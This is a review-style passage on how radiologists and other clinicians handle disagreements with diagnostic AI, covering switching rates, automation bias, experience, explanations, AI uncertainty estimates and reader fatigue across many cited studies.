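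A doctor and an AI system can agree and both be wrong, but the remaining risk of disease varies so much between patients that doctors don't need to treat every agreement alike. In the pulmonary embolism study, getting a second opinion on every disagreement would have required about 330 extra readings per 10,000 scans, while checking the agreements as well would have required 10,000. A hospital could review the disagreements and only those agreements that leave a substantial risk of disease.

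Pozzi and colleagues raise further objections with an imaginary case. A 75-year-old patient has a small clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism), kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Pulmonary embolism can need prompt treatment, so waiting for a second doctor could cause harm. The second doctor might also suggest a third option, and nobody would know how to settle that disagreement.

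Pozzi and colleagues recommend asking first why the doctor and the AI differ. For example, the AI may be relying mainly on the scan, while the doctor also knows that the patient is stable and fears bleeding. The doctor could then choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed at first. They conclude that no single procedure suits every disagreement.

This is a good argument against applying the rule to treatment decisions, which depend on the patient's wishes and allow many compromises. It is less persuasive for image reading, where the question is often narrower, such as whether there is a clot. The delay may also be manageable. In the American hospital system, diagnosis came an average of 3.7 hours after a doctor ordered the scan, so a few minutes with a colleague would add little if one were available. Screening mammograms are even less urgent.

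A second doctor's opinion is less useful if they just side with the first doctor over the AI. The Swedish panels' treatment of AI-only flags suggests that second doctors could do this. A hospital could reduce the risk by asking the second doctor to read the scan before seeing the first doctor's diagnosis or the AI result.

The first doctor's diagnosis may also not be independent of the AI's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a doctor could look at the AI result first and fit the diagnosis to it. There would then be no disagreement, and their rule would not apply. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis, much as the German safety net does.

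How much work the rule adds depends on how often the doctor and the AI disagree. It would add little in the American pulmonary embolism study, where they disagreed on about 3% of scans, but it would require a second doctor for most cases at the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. Kempt and Nagel accept that the rule gives up some of the time AI could save, and that the need for a diagnosis can outweigh concerns about responsibility where no doctor is available. Clinics with one radiologist, like two of the Kenyan sites that Zając and colleagues studied, would have to send disputed scans to a colleague elsewhere or let their radiologist decide alone.

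## Whether clinicians side with the right answer when the AI disagrees

A single reader or a panel settling a disagreement with AI can err by giving up a correct reading for a wrong AI result (over-reliance) or by keeping a wrong reading when the AI result is correct (under-reliance). *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement from five radiology societies, describes both errors and calls the rejection of useful results algorithmic aversion.

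### Two switching rates

Rejecting a correct AI answer and accepting a wrong one are different failures, and each needs its own measure. The correction rate is how often the reader switches to the AI's answer when the two disagree and the AI is right. The misled rate is how often the reader switches when they disagree and the AI is wrong. A perfect reader would have a correction rate of 100% and a misled rate of 0%.

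Suppose that a reader and an AI disagree on 100 images and the AI is right about 55 of them. The reader switches in 40% of those 55 cases and in 10% of the other 45. This corrects 22 errors and creates 4.5, a net gain of 17.5 correct readings. In general:

**net gain = (a × c) − ((100 − a) × m)**

Here *a* is the number of disagreements out of 100 in which the AI is right, *c* is the correction rate, and *m* is the misled rate. The table shows the effect of changing them.

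| AI right, out of 100 disagreements | Correction rate | Misled rate | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 40% | 10% | 22 | 4.5 | +17.5 |
| 55 | 100% | 100% | 55 | 45 | +10 |
| 55 | 40% | 50% | 22 | 22.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 40% | 10% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 40% | 10% | 4.8 | 8.8 | −4 |

The balance turns negative when the AI's share of correct answers falls below *m* ÷ (*c* + *m*), which is 20% for this reader. It also turns negative if the reader becomes too easily misled, even if the AI is no worse. The reader in the second row always defers to the AI and so corrects every error, but does less well overall than the selective reader in the first row.

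Many studies report a single figure instead. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", how often people change their initial answer to the AI's. The reader in the first row has a switch fraction of 26.5%. Someone who switched at random in 26.5% of cases would have the same figure but would correct about 15 errors and create 12.

Every error also counts equally in the net gain, however serious it is. If the 22 corrected errors were false alarms and the 4.5 new ones were missed cancers, patients could be worse off.

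### Who is usually right

Whether a reader should switch to the AI's answer often depends on how the tool compares with the reader. The fracture study mentioned earlier, *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested a tool on patients unlike most of those it was trained on. The 48 children had brittle bones, and 44% of their 336 images showed at least one fracture. Two senior pediatric radiologists set the reference standard together, and they could consult earlier X-rays and the reason for each examination.

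Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging read the images without that information. A majority of at least five radiologists was right in 76 of the 86 disagreements with the AI. In those 76, the AI had missed a fracture 52 times and raised a false alarm 24 times.

An individual radiologist should not expect to be right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements with the AI, though. The average radiologist correctly judged whether there was a fracture on 284 of the 336 images, and the AI did so on 276. Two readers' scores on a yes-or-no question can differ only because of the images they disagree on, so the average radiologist was right in only about eight more disagreements than the AI was. The AI was often wrong when it contradicted most of the group, but it could still be right when one radiologist made a mistake that the others avoided.

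This helps explain why the radiologists improved with a tool less accurate than they were. They read the images again at least eight weeks later with the AI results. On average, each changed 37 image verdicts to match the AI, and 31 of those changes were correct. They also changed about 13 to contradict the AI, and 6 of those were correct. People vary between readings anyway, as those 13 changes illustrate, so the AI did not necessarily cause all 37 changes that matched it.

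The results for individual fractures are less encouraging. Each radiologist removed about 35 fracture marks in agreement with the AI, and about 16 of these removals were mistakes. The AI helped them clear many false alarms, but the average number of fractures they found fell from 165 to 159 out of 206.

In the Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the AI was stronger relative to the readers. Seventeen radiologists read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Biopsy confirmed the cancers, and either a biopsy or two years without a cancer diagnosis ruled out cancer in the other women. When the AI and a reader disagreed, how often the AI was right depended heavily on whether its result was positive or negative.

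| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right in all disagreements | 174 of 319 (55%) | 238 of 380 (63%) | 560 of 838 (67%) |
| AI right when only the AI called the mammogram positive | 157 of 236 (67%) | 215 of 297 (72%) | 502 of 683 (73%) |
| AI right when only the reader called it positive | 17 of 83 (20%) | 23 of 83 (28%) | 58 of 155 (37%) |

For these images, an unexpected AI flag deserved serious attention, but the absence of a flag was a poor reason for a consultant to drop a suspicion of cancer.

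In a screening population with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the consultants and the AI would disagree on about 970 of every 10,000 mammograms if they made errors at the same rates as in the study. The AI would be right in about 18% of those disagreements, compared with 55% in the study. Only about 1% of the AI flags that consultants disagreed with would be cancers, and almost all of the consultants' suspicions that the AI did not share would be false alarms. A hospital would probably choose a stricter cut-off for screening, as the German safety net did. Even so, a clinician can't assume that the 55% or 67% applies in another setting.

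The Singapore paper does not specify whether it counted disagreements in the round with AI or the one without. The counts fit the published sensitivity and specificity only for the round with AI, so they cover disagreements that remained after the radiologists had seen the AI result. For example, the junior residents still called a cancer negative in 502 readings in which the AI had called it positive. These made up 22% of all their readings of cancers, a sign of considerable under-reliance.

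### When the AI is wrong on purpose

Some experiments deliberately include wrong AI results so that researchers can observe enough of them. Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues describe an early one in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, published in 2021. The main group was 47 medical students and doctors in their first year of practice, who had to decide whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung condition, from a CT image and a table of lung measurements.

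Each participant diagnosed one patient without AI advice, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. Jussupow and colleagues wrote the advice themselves but told participants it came from an AI with 90% accuracy. The image and measurements always indicated the right diagnosis.

Without advice, 77% of participants were right, compared with 90% after correct advice and 55% after wrong advice. Of the 44 people in the wrong-advice analysis, 36 first reached the right diagnosis, but only 24 finished with it. If none of the eight who began with a wrong diagnosis corrected it, 12 of the 36 gave up a correct answer, a misled rate of a third. By similar reasoning, four of the eight people whom the AI correctly contradicted switched to the right answer. The numbers are small, but in the same experiment some participants gave up correct answers after wrong advice and others kept wrong answers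 despite correct advice.

Participants thought aloud while they worked, so Jussupow and colleagues could follow how they decided. Some compared their confidence in the AI with their confidence in themselves and never returned to the image. One had identified COPD, but when she saw that the AI disagreed, she reasoned that she should go with the tool because she wasn't an expert. Another saw signs of COPD but settled on an incorrect diagnosis of "emphysema", which seemed to fit both the damaged lungs and the AI's answer of no COPD.

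Others invented reasons to dismiss the AI. One participant blamed a single lung density value, and another guessed that the software had received a badly rendered picture, although the values were consistent and the picture was fine. Participants who dismissed the AI this way were about as confident as those who had carefully reconsidered both answers. A clinician's confidence after a disagreement is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they considered it.

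Twelve radiologists with an average of nine years' experience did the same task. They ignored contradicting advice more often than the novices did, including when the advice was correct. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the novices', though a real difference could easily go undetected in a group of 12.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on wrong AI results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

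| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop compares readings after right suggestions with readings after wrong ones, so it is not a misled rate. A radiologist who misread a mammogram after a wrong suggestion might have misread it alone. The radiologists also had reason to trust a system that had just been right ten times in a row. The experiment is strong evidence that a wrong suggestion can influence even very experienced readers, but not of how often this happens with a real product.

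### Whether experience protects readers

More recent experiments also found that beginners were easier to mislead. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans of blood vessels in the brain. On scans with a false AI mark, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

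Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar divide among 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either right or wrong. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77% of cases with a right estimate and 45% of those with a wrong one. In malignant cases, their rates were 92% and 48%. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, recommended the right next step in about 90% of cases whether the estimate was right or wrong.

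Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave the residents written case descriptions, with no images to re-examine, and always included an AI estimate. Still, the advanced residents' accuracy held steady when the estimates were wrong, which suggests that they were not simply following the AI.

The largest comparison of individual radiologists seems to contradict this. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed chest X-ray readings by 140 radiologists with and without AI. The radiologists gave each possible finding a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured error as the distance from the reference. With AI, one radiologist's average error grew by 1.3 points while another's shrank by 1.4. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI predicted who would benefit.

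These results can be compatible, because Yu and colleagues measured the combined effect of right and wrong AI predictions. An experienced radiologist may be misled less often by wrong predictions but also corrected less often by right ones, as Jussupow and colleagues' small group appeared to be, and so gain no more overall than a beginner. The participants also differed, since Yu and colleagues studied practising radiologists, while the sharpest falls in the other experiments were among trainees and inexperienced readers.

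Yu and colleagues also found that weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more from the AI. They would have appeared to benefit more if the study had measured skill and improvement on the same images, because a radiologist who does badly on some images partly through bad luck will probably do better on them next time, with or without AI. Yu and colleagues therefore used separate sets of images for the two measurements, and the apparent advantage disappeared.

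The AI's accuracy mattered more. When its predicted probability was within 20 points of the reference, the radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When the prediction was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 17 points. Such large mistakes were rare (371 assessments, compared with more than 176,000 in the most accurate group), but the radiologists often failed to recognise them.

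### Readers who rarely switch

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 12 British radiographers who interpret X-rays. Each radiographer read 18 X-ray examinations of hands, arms or shoulders. For each examination, they saw the images first, then a heatmap, and finally the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal. The radiographers said they would change their initial diagnosis in 2 of 216 responses, might change it in 35, and would keep it in 179.

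The radiographers often had nothing to change, so this is weaker evidence of severe under-reliance than it appears. They fully disagreed with the AI's verdict in only 23 responses and partly disagreed in 46. The study also took the radiographers' own majority diagnosis as the truth, so the AI counted as wrong in the 4 of 30 examinations where it contradicted that majority. A correct AI result that contradicted most of the radiographers would have been scored as an error, so the study can't show how often they rejected good advice.

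Rainey and colleagues found that participants trusted the AI more when it agreed with them, but their trust was unrelated to their willingness to switch their answer. Surveys of how much clinicians trust a tool may therefore reveal little about what they do when it disagrees with them.

The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI result provide better evidence of under-reliance. The AI was usually right when it contradicted them, yet they kept nearly all their answers.

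### How readers can rely on the AI too much and too little

Both failures can come from the same habit of reasoning. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the experiment that produced the data Yu and colleagues used. In it, 227 radiologists read past chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the reference standard was the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

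The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. Their performance improved when the AI was confident and worsened when it was uncertain. It also improved when the radiologists were unsure and worsened when they were confident.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combine the two sources of information:

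**log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI result) + d × log(own odds)**

Odds are another way to express a probability, so a 20% chance of disease is odds of 1 to 4. The strength of the AI result is the probability of that result when the disease is present divided by its probability when the disease is absent. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have weights *b* and *d* of 1 and would judge the AI result by how much it adds to what they have already seen. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and neglected the overlap between its evidence and their own, as described earlier.

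An invented example shows how these mistakes interact. A radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia. The AI then gives a result that, on its own, is six times as likely with pneumonia as without it. The radiologist gives the AI half the weight it should have (*b* = 0.5) and ignores any overlap.

| | AI result mostly repeats what the radiologist saw | AI result is all new evidence |
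|---|---|---|
| Strength of the AI result on its own | 6 | 6 |
| Strength once the radiologist's reading is taken into account | 1.5 | 6 |
| Correct probability of pneumonia | 27% | 60% |
| Radiologist's estimate | 38% | 38% |

The radiologist reasons the same way both times but moves too far towards the AI in the first case and not far enough in the second. A study can therefore find both that clinicians undervalue AI and that AI misleads them. According to the model, a radiologist whose only mistake was to undervalue the AI would still benefit from it. AI assistance can do harm because the radiologist also counts shared evidence twice.

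Other differences between studies can make one failure more visible than the other. An experiment with many wrong AI results gives readers many chances to be misled, while one with an accurate tool mostly tests whether they accept its corrections. The reference standard can also change how much over-reliance a study measures. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), over-reliance was 15.6% when the researchers used the original labels for all 50 images, and 7.8% when they used independent radiologists' labels and kept only the 27 unambiguous images. In all the remaining cases of over-reliance, participants accepted the AI's failure to detect disease.

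### When the AI gives persuasive reasons

Language models can support a disagreement with an argument or sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested one that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 written multiple-choice questions, saw the model's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could then change their own answer.

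The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched answers in 64% of cases when they were wrong and the model was right, and gave up a correct answer in 35% of cases when the model was wrong. Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one source supported the model.

| Physician's view of the sources | Correction rate | Misled rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
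| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians were right to take the sources seriously. On questions that three physicians had rated, the model was correct 93% of the time when at least two of them thought the sources supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. But when the sources seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians who had first answered correctly changed their minds.

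The sources may not have caused all of this difference. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign convincing and unconvincing sources, so a physician already inclined to accept the model's answer may have found its sources more convincing. The physicians also had no image to check, so a persuasive citation could have influenced them more than it would a radiologist looking at a scan.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment outside clinical image reading, compared ways of presenting AI advice that was right in 75% of trials. Participants who saw only an overall recommendation followed correct advice 68% of the time and rejected wrong advice 44% of the time. When the system also showed separate advice for each type of data and explained it in words, participants followed correct advice more often (77%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35%).

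The fuller presentation made participants more likely to follow the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. They still made more correct decisions overall (67%, up from 62%) because most of the advice was right. If participants responded to right and wrong advice at the same rates, the benefit would disappear if the AI were right in fewer than about 47% of trials.

Experience with AI may also matter. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations led participants with no AI experience to adopt a wrong suggestion 73% of the time, compared with 37% for those with experience. But bar charts misled the experienced group in 59% of cases.

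### Remedies that researchers have tested

Showing clinicians the AI result later may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Jussupow and colleagues tried this with another 21 novices, who saw the image and measurements before the advice. Compared with the main group, fewer of them based their diagnosis on the AI, but more ignored it when it contradicted them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

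The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study learned how the AI's accuracy compared with that of radiologists, saw its output for 50 example patients, and had to pass a comprehension test. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. The radiologists still combined its predictions badly with their own readings, so general information about a tool's accuracy is evidently not enough to teach people when to follow it.

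Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use, improved their performance. Knowing that a patient has a cough, for example, makes it easier to judge whether a shadow is an infection.

AI that explains its results is a popular recommendation. Conti, Capetti and colleagues recommend it in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, along with training and standard procedures for reading breast images. The experiments with sources and written explanations suggest that hospitals should be careful with explanations, because one that raises the correction rate can also raise the misled rate. A test that measures only how often clinicians accept the AI's advice would make such an explanation look better than it is.

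Asking readers why they switched could be more informative. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), some radiology residents changed their rating of a mammogram because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked. About as many did so because they trusted the AI more than themselves. A colleague can check the first reason against the image. When residents changed only their confidence, they mostly gave the second reason. The study did not test whether recording these reasons leads to better decisions.

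Agarwal and colleagues propose avoiding many disagreements. They used their experimental data to calculate who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. In most cases, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see the AI result. If radiologists correctly combined the AI result with their own reading, it would be best to show it to them much more often. The researchers calculated this from past cases and did not test the arrangement in a hospital. The arrangement would also remove the second opinion from most readings, so a mistake by the AI or the radiologist would be less likely to be noticed.

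Since experience doesn't reliably predict which radiologists benefit from AI, Yu and colleagues suggest testing how each radiologist responds to a tool on images typical of their patients. Such a test would need many images. If a radiologist and the AI disagreed on 80 images and the AI was wrong about 36 of them, a finding that it misled the radiologist on 10% of those 36 would be based on only three or four readings.

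## Unclear images, tired readers and time pressure

How closely a clinician follows the AI can change from one image to the next and over the course of a day. Many clinicians say the AI is most useful when they can't decide what an image shows or when they are tired. In those conditions they may also find it hardest to tell whether the AI is right.

### Doubtful moles

Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, collected the views of 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, nearly all of them through interviews. They were 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners (GPs) with an interest in skin cancer, and seven melanographers, who photograph patients' skin and pick out suspicious spots for a doctor. Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had used AI tools in their clinics or in research.

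Experienced clinicians mostly used the AI to confirm decisions they had already made. For the few lesions they were still unsure about after a full examination, they consulted the AI much as they would a colleague. One GP called it "swarm intelligence", while a dermatologist who had second-guessed a decision after using it compared it to a "less expert colleague".

The answer affects how much weight a clinician gives the AI, but settling it would require data on the AI's accuracy on doubtful lesions, which interviews can't provide. Partridge and colleagues note that some skin-imaging platforms offer AI assessments that nobody has yet validated for clinical decisions.

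The AI's result did not change what some clinicians did. One dermatologist would remove a worrying lesion even if the AI classified it as benign, and would do the same after disagreeing with a colleague. Others hoped that a benign result would spare patients an unnecessary biopsy. Skipping the biopsy means trusting a benign result for lesions that the clinician found hard to judge, and a wrong result would leave a melanoma in place.

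Clinicians also have information that a photograph lacks. One melanographer mentioned whether a spot feels rough or soft, whether it itches, and how long it has been there. Partly for this reason, some participants thought only experts should use the AI, even though beginners seemed to have the most to gain. Experienced melanographers said new colleagues used it as a guide, and one melanographer said she relied on it most when she started.

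### Images that are also hard for the AI

Consulting the AI about an unclear image makes most sense if the images that are hard for clinicians are easier for the AI. But some images are hard for both, as in the melanoma readings that Wies and colleagues tabulated.

*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) gives some support for this in mammography. It calculates how radiologists' results would change if an AI first cleared the mammograms with the lowest scores. A model that allowed for the correlation between the radiologists' and the AI's assessments closely matched the calculated results. But the correlation covers all the mammograms, so it is only modest evidence about the hardest ones.

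An AI's accuracy is hard to measure on images that divide experts, because expert opinion is often the reference standard. If five radiologists split three to two over a shadow on a chest X-ray, comparing the AI with the majority shows only whether it agreed with the three. Researchers sometimes leave out ambiguous images, which makes the reference standard more reliable but removes the cases on which a clinician would most want help.

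An image can also be hard for the AI but not for the clinician. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI was trained on one collection of tissue images, and the participants saw images from three. The researchers attribute the AI's errors to differences between the collections. A pathologist may hardly notice a change in staining that causes the AI to make mistakes.

The AI's score may not reflect this. A score of 3 out of 100 means the software found little sign of cancer, but it doesn't show whether the software was trained on similar images. Such a low score may reassure an unsure clinician even when it deserves little weight.

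### AI that reports its own uncertainty

Some newer systems are designed to estimate when their results are unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one for screening mammograms that Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented at the RSNA conference in December 2026. It puts each case in a "rule-in" zone if a positive AI result is reliable, a "rule-out" zone if a negative result is reliable, or an uncertain zone. Radiologists are advised to rely on their own assessment in uncertain cases.

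| | Unaided reading | Standard AI | AI with uncertainty zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative results that were correct | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The gain in sensitivity is large, but the test differed greatly from ordinary screening. About a third of the mammograms that unaided readers called negative showed cancer, so the set must have contained far more cancer than a screening programme finds. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly. Some of the gain may have come from readers being more willing to call mammograms positive, or the study may have been too small to detect differences in those two measures. Bahl said that larger reader studies were needed.

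When a radiologist wants a second opinion on a difficult mammogram, the AI system may decline to give one. This is still useful because the radiologist then knows to ask a person instead.

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tested an AI that gave each mammogram a probability of malignancy and an estimate of how uncertain that probability was, Healthcare in Europe reports. When the uncertainty was low, the AI cleared the woman or recalled her without a radiologist. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram.

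The researchers applied this method to 41,469 past Dutch screening examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The method would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, similar to the results when two radiologists read every examination. AJMC quotes the researchers as saying that the AI had a higher AUC on the examinations it classed as certain, so the uncertainty estimate helped identify less reliable results. Verboom told RSNA that screening was "not there yet" for sending women home without a radiologist seeing their mammograms.

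An uncertainty estimate can be wrong. One measure Verboom and colleagues used was entropy, calculated from the AI's average score for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is highest when the score is 50% and falls to zero as the score approaches 0% or 100%. If the AI gave a cancer a score of 2%, the entropy would be low, and the system could class this wrong answer as certain.

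Clinicians also have to respond sensibly to the uncertainty they see. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, a 2026 paper, nine physicians made 270 assessments of outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal MRI scans. When they had uncertainty information, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. This is an improvement only if they trusted the accurate outlines more and spent less time on those, and the averages don't show whether they did.

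In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave radiographers and students heatmaps and AI diagnoses with confidence percentages. The feedback generally improved accuracy, except when the AI was wrong or when students read abnormal X-rays. The percentages were evidently not enough warning of the AI's errors.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, is more encouraging. In 11 of the studies, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, helped by features such as signals of the AI's certainty. But three of those 11 also linked reliance on the AI to problems such as automation bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

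Clinicians can also become more certain without changing their diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence, usually upward, in 19.2% of readings after seeing the AI result, but changed the mammogram's BI-RADS category in only 9.7%. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from looking at the images twice. The study had no comparison group that reread them without AI.

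### What radiologists say about tiredness

The radiologists in *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, a 2025 study from Singapore, liked the AI for routine work and as a guard against mistakes when they were tired, but trusted it less with complex cases. The researchers surveyed 17 radiologists, who had each read at least 500 mammograms with AI, and interviewed ten, some of whom had used AI for only six months.

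But only seven of the 17 agreed that AI reduced their workload. The others said it added work because they spent longer on cases where it disagreed with them. One interviewee felt "obliged to investigate more" when the AI flagged a mammogram they had thought normal. Another described AI marks that had no matching abnormality in the second view of the breast. An AI that raises many false alarms could therefore tire readers.

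### Why the time of day is a poor measure of tiredness

In the hospital records studied in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, radiologists rejected 18.5% of positive results from AI clot detection on the day shift, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.123), although this pattern would be expected if tired radiologists deferred more to the AI. They overruled 1.7–1.8% of negative AI results on every shift.

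The comparison by shift doesn't account for sleep or hours already worked. A radiologist who slept all afternoon and starts work at 11 p.m. may be more alert than a colleague at the end of a day shift. The emergency department also ordered a larger share of the scans at night (83.2%) than by day (76.5%). This difference would lower the night-time rejection rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, because radiologists rejected positive results at similar rates for emergency scans (15.9%) and other scans (17.2%). Differences in staffing or in how ill the patients were could matter more.

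Hospitals can also make nights less tiring. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) found that seniors corrected emergency reports slightly less often at night than by day, though the difference wasn't significant. Radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night, compared with 26 by day. The hospital limited shifts to 12 hours and gave staff 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it.

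Other hospitals found more errors at night. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which the rate of major discrepancies for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels was 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. For X-rays, ultrasound and other CT scans, the rates were almost identical (0.13% and 0.14%). In another study it cites, errors occurred an average of nine hours into the shift, which suggests that hours worked may be a better measure than the time of day.

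### Studies that measured tiredness or time spent reading

*Fatigue in radiology* describes an older experiment in which Krupinski and colleagues had 20 radiologists and 20 residents look for fractures before and after a day's work. The readers reported more fatigue and eye strain afterwards, and their AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Diagnostic Imaging reports that 12 radiologists in a small Emory University study were slower and less accurate on the morning after a night shift.

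In the largest study, readers' sensitivity did not change measurably over 200 consecutive examinations in a session. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed English screening mammograms from 1,069,566 women, read by 360 experts without AI. The share of women whom readers wanted to recall fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th examination, mostly because of fewer false alarms. Average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

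In part of the study, two experts read the same batches in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so difficult mammograms at the start of each session probably did not cause this pattern. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers became less willing to call a mammogram suspicious, not worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. The readers chose when to take breaks, so the result may not hold for someone who has to keep going.

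In a Norwegian study that they discuss, false-positive recalls also fell over the first 100 examinations in a session, by 10 per 1,000, while cancers detected fell by 0.2 per 1,000. In an American study described in RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*, less experienced radiologists recalled more women later in the day. Tiredness may therefore affect less experienced radiologists differently, although time of day is not the same as position in a session.

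Readers can also feel and look tired without becoming less accurate. In *Take a break*, Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023) used cameras to track the blinks of British readers as they read 40 three-dimensional mammograms in just under two hours. One group had a break every 40 minutes and the other worked straight through. Those without breaks reported a larger increase in fatigue and had slower blinks, but both groups were 87% accurate.

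That doesn't prove breaks are unnecessary. In the group without breaks, median sensitivity fell from 100% in the first half to 90% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The set contained only 19 cancers, and the researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random.

None of these studies tested how tired readers use AI. If readers become less willing to call mammograms suspicious as a session goes on, they might also dismiss more of the AI's correct marks.

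### Whether AI helps more later in the day

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on live video as a doctor examines the bowel. The usual measure is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Two studies compared early and late procedures with and without AI.

| | No AI, early | No AI, late | AI, early | AI, late |
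|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal study | 39.4% | 40.9% | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* | 13.7% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 22.1% |

The Montreal figures come from 1,700 procedures analysed by Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) in *COMPUTER-AIDED COLONOSCOPY ALERT FATIGUE AND ITS EFFECT ON ADENOMA DETECTION*. The AI's benefit disappeared after each doctor's third procedure of the day. Huang and colleagues suggest the cause was alert fatigue, meaning that the doctors responded less to the marks after seeing many of them. By contrast, in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), doctors without AI found far fewer adenomas in later sessions than in earlier ones, while those with AI found nearly as many. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025) also found a larger gain from AI after noon (15.6%)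 than before noon (11.0%).

These results may conflict partly because the Montreal doctors didn't get worse in later procedures even without AI, so AI had no decline to prevent. The order of procedures is also only a proxy for fatigue. And a colonoscopist has to steer a camera while watching for marks, so radiologists may not respond in the same way.

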